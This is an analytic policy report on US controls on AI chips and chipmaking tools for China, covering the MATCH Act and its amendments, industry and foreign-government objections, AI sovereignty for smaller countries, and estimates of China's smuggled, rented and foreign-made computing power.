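How much tools matter compared with chips depends on how long the contest lasts. A new machine needs a factory around it, which takes years to build and tune, while imported chips can be in use within weeks. Anyone who expects the decisive advances in AI within two years should worry more about this year's chip sales, while over ten years tools matter far more. American Compass and its allies ask for stronger controls on both. That position is consistent, because selling China tools while refusing it chips would help it replace those chips.

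### What the MATCH Act would do

The most ambitious attempt to write this policy into law is a U.S. House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it on April 2, 2026, with five cosponsors from each party. Its opening findings state that AI and similar applications "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power."

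Within 60 days of the act becoming law, and every year after, Commerce and State Department officials would list the tools China cannot replace. A tool would qualify if no "country of concern" makes it in high volume and about as well as the world's leading seller does. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add some others. This test addresses the complaint that banning a tool China already makes would only cost allied firms sales.

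The bill would put some tools on the list whatever the officials found. The most important are all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics." Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next. A rule that banned only the most precise machines would let a fab buy slightly worse ones and make up the difference with extra patterning steps. Nvidia used the same kind of gap with its A800 and H800 chips. The bill also lists cobalt deposition tools, etching tools that work at very low temperatures, and tools for making the vertical connections through stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory needs.

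The ban on listed tools would cover all of China. American rules already restrict many sales according to what the buyer's factory makes, but a machine can move from a factory making car chips to one making AI chips, and the seller may never find out. A countrywide ban removes the need to trust the buyer, but it also hits Chinese production of ordinary chips, which uses the same machines. The bill exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

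A stricter rule would apply to particular factories. The findings name 15 Chinese companies, including Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the toolmakers NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. Findings have no legal force, but the definitions cover many of the same companies. They include any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips, and any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns, controls or has ever owned. They also include partners in joint ventures and research agreements. These facilities would lose access to everything Washington can control, including tools that other Chinese buyers could still get.

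American toolmakers would lose sales under these rules, and Dutch and Japanese rivals could take those sales. The bill therefore gives allied governments 150 days to adopt the same controls. American diplomats would start negotiating at once and brief Congress by day 90 on their progress and what incentives might help. By day 150, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier had matched the rules or give Congress a list of those that hadn't. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps.

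If a country still hadn't acted, Washington would have to impose the controls itself. The bill covers foreign machines that contain any controlled American content, or any chip presumed to come from American technology. Based on CSIS's reading of the similar December 2024 rule, that means any machine with a chip in it. Washington could also restrict components. For example, it could forbid Cymer, an ASML-owned company in San Diego that makes lasers for ASML's DUV machines, to supply lasers for machines bound for China. If an ally later adopted matching rules, Washington could lift the American controls on its exports, but would reimpose them within 60 days of a finding that the ally had weakened its own.

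This threat is meant to make voluntary agreement more likely, but it could drive the Dutch and Japanese governments away from joint controls if it puts more pressure on them than they will accept.

### What the amendments removed

Baumgartner soon offered a gentler replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | Bill of April 2 | Replacement of April 20 |
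|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| License applications for listed tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing tools in targeted factories | License required, with a policy of denial | License required, with no set answer |
| Immersion DUV machines | All of them, in plain words | Machines that meet entries on the US control list |
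| Chinese companies | 15 named in the findings; Huawei and Hua Hong covered by name | No list; clause on Huawei and Hua Hong gone |
| Partners of the targeted companies | Covered | Clause gone |

Some of these cuts are smaller than they look. A Huawei fab that makes advanced chips would still qualify as a target because of what it makes. Chinese toolmakers remain covered, and so do SMIC, CXMT and YMTC to the extent that US controls already restricted them at the start of 2026. The new lithography wording widens a control-list entry by dropping one technical condition, but it no longer states plainly that every immersion machine counts.

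The replacement also adds some pressure. American officials would have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new controls and the penalties for breaking them. The yearly review would cover components such as lasers, optics and the power generators that etching tools use.

A more important addition is a clause stating that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that allied rules do not match in practice. The clause protects American toolmakers from being the only ones to lose the Chinese market. But an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands might use it as a reason to do nothing, even though the rest of the act requires it to act.

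In June, Baumgartner offered a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defense bill. It keeps the 240 days and most of the April replacement, but has officials consult allies when they draw up the list of tools. It also shortens the list of tools covered automatically and lets officials keep some reports to Congress confidential. All three versions would expire after five years.

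### Why servicing is the sharpest provision

A ban on sales does not affect the machines already in Chinese factories; only the rules on servicing and spare parts do. Chinese firms have had years to buy machines, and the threat of a ban encourages them to buy more. The bill therefore requires officials who want to extend the deadline to explain how they are preventing stockpiling.

An immersion DUV machine needs constant maintenance. Its laser sends out thousands of pulses of light a second, and the electrical discharge that produces them slowly wears out the chamber, which engineers have to replace. The lenses, the sensors and the parts that hold water between the lens and the wafer also age. The stage that carries the wafer moves very fast and has to stop within a few nanometers of the right place. The manufacturer updates the software that measures and corrects small errors. Its engineers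 often work inside the customer's factory because a stopped lithography machine holds up everything behind it.

The MATCH Act's definition of servicing covers nearly all of this work, on site or remote, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a manufacturing process. The existing American ban on helping China's advanced fabs doesn't bind Dutch or Japanese engineers, and the bill is meant to close that gap.

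Without service, the machines would keep running for a while but make more mistakes. Small errors do the most damage to advanced chips because a fab without EUV has to print so many layers accurately. Suppose a chip needs 30 critical exposures and each succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. About 86 percent of the chips survive. If poor calibration lowers the success rate to 98 percent, only about 55 percent survive, so the fab loses more than a third of its output even though every machine is still running.

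Machines would then start to break down. If a fab with 100 machines lost a fifth of those remaining each year, it would have 33 after five years. It could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines, storing spares in advance, training its own technicians or hiring engineers away from the manufacturer. Output would fall more slowly if the fab had prepared well, so a ban that allies argued over for a year would do less harm to China than one that came as a surprise.

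Restrictions on servicing also take effect sooner than other tool controls. Refusing to sell a new machine affects production years from now, while refusing a replacement laser chamber could affect it within months. For supporters who think the next few years will decide the contest, that makes servicing restrictions more valuable than the ban on sales.

The original version would have refused service for every controllable tool in the targeted companies' factories, even old machines that make chips for cars and appliances. The April replacement requires a license without promising to refuse it, so Washington can cut off an advanced fab and spare an ordinary one. Washington can also threaten to withdraw whatever service it still allows. The risk for supporters is that a later administration could grant the licenses.

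### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Export controls were still in dispute on December 8, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might be postponed to the next year. The Dutch trade minister was on the way to Washington to argue against the act.

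House Republicans released the final text, which included the MATCH Act, later that day. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within the week. The Senate would then have to pass the bill and the president sign it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described Congress as on track to pass the bill within days.

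Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final version was softer than the original. It would still bar the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. This would tighten controls, but more narrowly than the April 2 ban.

The same defense bill contains two measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. McGuire added that the bill would also require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The Business Times reported that the package gained momentum from a Senate hearing at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. Concern about smuggled chips thus helped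 advance a bill that also covers chipmaking tools, although much of the trade in those tools was legal.

The main cost would fall on companies outside the United States. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Pete Ricketts, the leading Senate advocate of the MATCH Act, says the bill is necessary to stop China from developing its own chip industry. Critics reply that the controls give China more reason to build one.

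### Why China would have no reason to accept limits

MIRI's agreement would give China something in return for accepting limits. The MATCH Act offers relief to allies that adopt American rules but has no equivalent for China. Even if China stopped training large models and let inspectors into every data center, the act would still deny it chipmaking tools.

The act also puts no limit on American AI, so China would be giving up its own progress for nothing while its main rival went ahead. For people who think superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, the biggest weakness of denial is that it may slow China but does nothing to slow the United States, which is in the lead.

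Supporters can answer that China might have broken an agreement anyway, and that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and test its models carefully. The lead does make it easier to be cautious, but it has to be large enough that companies and officials feel safe giving some of it up. They also have to want to, because nothing in the act requires them to slow down.

The supplier group could also deny China access first and seek an agreement later. China has more to gain from joining an agreement while it still needs ASML's machines and engineers than after it has learned to do without them. This would work only if Washington were willing to trade the controls away and Beijing believed that it was. Writing the controls into law makes the offer harder to believe, because a president could not lift them without Congress until the five years ran out.

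## The case for keeping sales and access open

Nvidia, ASML, the Chinese government, smaller allies of the United States and developers of open-weight models all oppose wide restrictions, but for different reasons. A policy that satisfied one of them might do nothing for the others. Permission to sell more chips in Shanghai, for example, would please Nvidia but wouldn't help a French ministry that had just lost access to an American model.

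### Why Nvidia wants to sell chips to China

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States is best off when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. So even the biggest seller is not asking for unrestricted trade. Huang's principles would let Washington allow limited sales of older chips to China, roughly as it did in 2026 when it licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200.

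Two days earlier, Huang had warned two House committees that shutting out American suppliers would give Huawei a protected market in China. He said America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips will often prefer them because its programmers already know the software. Huawei then has less money for its next design and fewer users to find faults in its chips. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei instead. Huang told the broadcaster CNA that the restrictions had already created openings for Huawei and several Chinese startups (IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*).

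The comparison with 5G is limited because American manufacturers had mostly stopped building mobile networks before 5G arrived. Huawei's success shows that a country with no big seller has little say over what others install, but not what happens when a country restricts its own leading seller.

Huang also sees exports as a source of influence. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said exports bring in revenue, taxes and jobs, and let the rest of the world build on "American technology and standards." Some of that influence comes from habit, since engineers who learn one company's software tend to stay with it. The rest comes from the US government's ability to cut customers off, but each time it does so, it gives customers a reason to look for another supplier.

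*Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, by Milton Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes the clearest argument that foreign sales pay for research. Mueller thinks American chip, cloud and software companies can invest so much because they sell to the whole world. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued China's AI market at $50 billion. But Nvidia had plenty of customers and money in 2026. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. While advanced packaging was scarce, Nvidia could probably sell elsewhere most of what it didn't sell in China. Lost sales would hurt its research much more in a slump.

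Beijing also decides what Chinese companies buy, which is a bigger difficulty for Nvidia. The company reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s that Washington had licensed. Mueller adds that the Chinese government discourages purchases from Nvidia and in 2024 launched a $47 billion fund for its own chip industry. Sales may affect the pace of Chinese chipmaking, but they can't remove the government's wish to be independent.

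Mueller also rejects the idea that AI is a weapon or a race with a finish line, and predicts that controls on computing will keep spreading through the digital economy. They have already spread from chips and tools in 2022 to memory in 2024 and remote access in 2026, which could mean that the policy is failing or just that officials are closing gaps as they find them. The claim that there is no race is harder to accept if AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, because a small lead could then grow.

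### Whose interests are at stake

Nvidia would profit from the policy it recommends. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting the company's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). For years Huang had assured people that nobody was smuggling Nvidia chips into China. On December 1 he spent nearly 12 hours with House investigators and mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

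That is a good reason to distrust Huang's assurances about smuggling. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that restrictions help Huawei, because outsiders can check that claim and Mueller, who has no chips to sell, makes it too. Supporters of the controls also have interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Mueller accuses a few big American companies of lobbying for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competition.

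### Why ASML's argument is different

ASML makes a similar claim about lithography machines. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). The company has a large Chinese business to protect, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

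But ASML sells the machines used to make chips. Even if Dassen is right that continued sales would set Chinese lithography companies back by five years, Chinese fabs would have more and better machines during that time, and some of their output would be AI chips for Huawei. The policy would protect ASML from Chinese competition but help Huawei compete with Nvidia. A government could therefore accept Huang's argument and reject Dassen's, allowing sales of finished chips to China but not the tools to make them.

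ASML's better argument is that its machines need servicing. A fab that keeps buying from ASML also keeps relying on its engineers and spare parts, so the Dutch government could still slow that fab down in a crisis by cutting off service. It loses that option once the fab has switched to Chinese machines. Whether keeping the option is worth the extra chips the fab makes in the meantime depends on when the crisis comes and whether the Dutch would actually use it.

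### Beijing's complaint

The Chinese government objects to the controls on principle. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires licenses for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk that chips will end up in Chinese hands (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," Beijing's term for applying one country's law in another. Guo said that Washington had overstretched the idea of national security and was interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. China's commerce ministry made much the same complaint that day (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

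The charge of overstretching has some force. Washington would reply that a seller can't know whether a chip will run a translation service or help choose targets for missiles. The same is true of most computers, so this reasoning puts no obvious limit on what should be controlled. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would have participating states license exports of ordinary phone chips.

Some American allies agree with Beijing on jurisdiction. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and objected to Washington extending its law to Dutch companies, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). But China has been inconsistent in criticizing the use of export controls beyond a country's borders. In October 2025 it announced rare earth controls that covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials,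 then suspended them the next month after talks with Washington.

Beijing has offered an alternative in general terms. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and said that AI should not become a game for a few countries and companies. More concretely, Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models. But a state that relied on those releases would have no guarantee that they would continue. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has its own export controls and could restrict later models, for example after somebody used one to attack Chinese interests.

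### Access that a foreign government can switch off

Most countries neither make advanced chips nor train leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that these countries have a security problem because another government can withdraw their access within days. In June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models without warning after the US order to the company. Some businesses had to stop mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

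Withdrawing access does little to stop attackers, who can download open-weight models, remove the safeguards and run them anywhere, or use closed models through ordinary accounts. The country that lost access could face hackers with capable AI while its own defenders had to work without it. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most intrusions still succeed because of basic security failings, so the danger is mostly in the future.

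They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies paid to duplicate a working system because they couldn't fully trust a promise of access. Countries may distrust promises of access to AI just as much, but few could afford to build their own.

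| What a country might control | Approximate cost | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |
| Its own data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for laws and institutions | Yes |
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Yes |
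| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes |
| Training of new models at the leaders' pace | $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips, before other costs | Only for the United States and China |

The costs in the table are Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates. The last row is out of reach mainly because its cost keeps growing. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or more than 40-fold in three years. But a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, and a determined country can build something like last year's model.

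Money alone doesn't make a country independent in AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and has accepted limits on working with China. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend layers of protection. Important organizations should have at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Each country should store that model's weights itself, own enough chips to run it, and regularly practice switching to it. Governments should negotiate published criteria for any cutoff, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends anyway. Small countries should share computing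 centers. All of them should keep training people and fixing basic security weaknesses, which buys more protection per pound today than training a model does.

This plan needs far fewer chips than competing with the leaders. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of about 50,000 chips would have been enough for more than 700 such systems. So the sovereignty argument is compatible with a cap on a country's chip purchases if the supply is dependable.

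It is harder to reconcile with a members-only agreement. An outside state could not count on getting even the 64 chips. Smaller countries now have some insurance because the United States and China are rivals. If the two led the agreement together, having one supplier from each would be a much weaker safeguard, because both governments could cut the customer off at the same time.

### What open-weight models add

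In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted two public letters, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, regardless of whether its weights are public. In the second letter, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect.

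Huang argued similarly that month and warned about concentrating power in a few closed providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Open models are cheaper, so customers may have more left to spend on hardware such as Nvidia's. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, argued the opposite in Washington.

The argument that openness allows outside scrutiny is separate from the argument that it spreads benefits more widely. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer objects. But selected outsiders can also examine closed models by arrangement. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, they compared it with closed American models running with some of their safeguards turned off. Scrutiny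 may therefore require wide access for researchers chosen by someone other than the developer, but not the release of weights to everyone.

Wider benefits are harder to provide unless developers publish model weights. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers, or a ministry adapting a model to a language with few speakers, needs weights that no supplier can take back. Criminals can use published weights just as freely, and in the institutes' tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

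Mueller recalls the 1990s, as do Woodward and Rogoyski, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, companies protested, and Washington dropped most of the rules by 2000. The precedent suggests that controls on model weights could fail too, since people can also copy weights for almost nothing. It applies poorly to chips, which can't be downloaded. The comparison is also limited because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

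### Would a members-only agreement freeze today's order?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, no matter how well other countries behave. Critics fear that an AI agreement would divide the world permanently in the same way. Under the MIRI draft, a country that joined without a chip industry would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to start one. It would accept a lasting disadvantage to help solve a problem it did not create.

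Defenders can reply that the United States and China would also give up more advanced AI, and that members would get something in return. Under the MIRI team's proposal, new members could use the coalition's computing clusters, and existing models would stay available for safe applications such as medicine. In a similar exchange, the nuclear treaty promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

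The promise of safe applications is fairly believable, because serving one more country with an existing model costs little compared with building it, and the coalition would gain from each new member. The promise of shared computing is weaker if the clusters are in another country. A country that rented chips could lose access to all of them on the first day of a cutoff, whereas it would lose chips it owned only as they wore out.

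The coalition could make its offer more credible by letting members keep inspected chips at home, which MIRI's sales rules already allow. It could also publish the grounds for a cutoff and require a vote that no single government controls. Remote shutoff switches on those chips would remove most of that reassurance.

The coalition would also have to resist making exceptions. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed nuclear trade with it anyway in 2008, even though other countries had accepted full inspections to qualify. If a powerful outside state could get AI chips on similar terms, smaller states would have less reason to accept the limits.

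Even with all these guarantees, the offer would give members a supply of AI but no way to reach the standing of the United States or China. Open sales would not make countries equal either. Most countries faced few limits on buying chips in 2025, yet a handful of American companies held most of the world's AI computing power at the end of the year. Huang's own principles would also keep the United States first in line.

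## Do controls on chips work by themselves?

Chip controls have left Chinese companies with far less computing power than American ones. Chinese companies have still trained good models, partly with chips that were smuggled into China, rented abroad or made for them in Taiwan. The US government tried to close some of these routes in November 2026. Even perfect enforcement would only slow an outside state down, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability.

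### How far behind China is

Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI by Cottier and Bye (2026), estimated its capacity from satellite images. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much power the chips can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them seemed to be running by August. Cottier and Bye then inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales that the racks held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

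Huawei's Horinger data center has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, once Huawei finishes a building that was under construction in August.

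China could have spread its chips over more and smaller sites, so national totals matter more than the size of one campus. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's at the end of 2025, which implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's total. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put American capacity at roughly seven times China's in November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that the computing power China will own in 2026 is less than 5 percent of America's. The estimates probably differ so much because some include smuggled or rented chips and others don't.

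The controls caused only part of the gap between American and Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and Chinese companies might not have matched that even in an open market. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The clearest sign that the controls have an effect is the price of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at as much as one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. Buyers would not pay that much if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful.

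Chinese developers say much the same. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to a smaller training run. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders as playing down the chances of catching up. A company gains little by telling its customers that it is short of chips, though some of these leaders may have been hoping for more state support.

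Software problems worsen China's chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, and described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented. Chinese developers can work around these problems with some difficulty. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

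The controls look much less impressive when you compare models rather than chips. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end, and treats that as bad news for China. After several years of controls, and with seven times the computing power, the United States leads by less than a year.

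### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about eight times Horinger's computing power. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains, and scales that figure up to account for undiscovered cases. The other starts with the number of sellers in China's gray market and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

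The two methods' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of it had been discovered. The alleged totals could also be too high, since most of the allegations have not been proved in court and some of the chips may have ended up elsewhere.

The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, but their computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Customs officers who stopped the same share of chips every year would therefore let more computing power through each time Nvidia improved its products.

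Enforcement has become stricter since then. American prosecutors have charged several people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List in November 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation over missing Nvidia chips. These actions may have reduced smuggling, but no estimate for 2026 is good enough to show whether they did.

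### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one remotely, and until November 2026 this was usually legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives examples of Chinese companies getting access to Nvidia chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so that contract covered nearly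 half as much computing power as Horinger.

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese customers rent outside China. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that leading American AI companies use. That left about 9 million that Chinese customers could be renting. The deals reported by journalists came to about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is closer to this lower number. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about a million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relaying the *South China Morning Post* in October 2026, also gave a million for that year and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, though this was before Washington changed the rules.

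Renting chips is less dangerous to the supplier than selling them, because the supplier keeps the chips and can cut the customer off. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI by watching how customers use American clouds. Tan also argues for waiting because Washington can cut off rentals only once, so it should save the threat until it needs it. That is reasonable if the need comes late, but after the rental ends, the customer keeps any model it trained on the chips and everything its engineers learned.

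Chinese companies could also own chips abroad. After Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, many sellers were unsure whether they still needed a license to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The Commerce Department said in May 2026 that they did. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips sellers had shipped in the meantime. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let legitimate data-center operators keep using and servicing what they already had.

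### Chips from foreign fabs, and chips bought earlier

Huawei can't legally hire TSMC to make its AI chips, but another company can place the order and pass the chips on. CSIS reported in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B that ended up with Huawei. Each 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million 910Cs, equivalent to about 760,000 H100s.

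Cottier and Bye put sales at 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Those chips would have needed about 2.4 million dies, and if the officials were right, TSMC could have made most of those dies. This gap in the controls may therefore have contributed more to Horinger than Chinese fabs did.

China also bought chips legally before Washington restricted them. Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion in sales of Nvidia's H20 between its introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s. The H100 comparison understates the H20's value for running models, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic but has faster memory than the H100. Some sales have since become legal again. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since January 2026 the Bureau has considered applications to sell the H200 and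 similar chips to China case by case. King reports a limit of 75,000 chips per customer.

| Route | Estimated H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 1 million, possibly far more | 2026 |
| Huawei chips with TSMC dies | Up to about 760,000 | Dies made by early 2025 |
| H20 chips bought legally | About 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |

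These figures add up to more than 2 million, but the total is rough because they have different dates and wide margins of error. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts estimate the total computing power available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, at 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Most of China's computing power may therefore have come from foreign fabs, and tighter chip controls could have made the shortage much worse.

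### What the November 2026 rule closes and leaves open

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies immediately, but the Bureau will take public comments and may change it. It has three main parts.

The part on data centers covers rented chips without treating renting as an export. Anyone shipping advanced AI chips to an overseas data center needs a license if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries, wherever they are. A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Those already serving them had 90 days to get one, until February 17, 2027.

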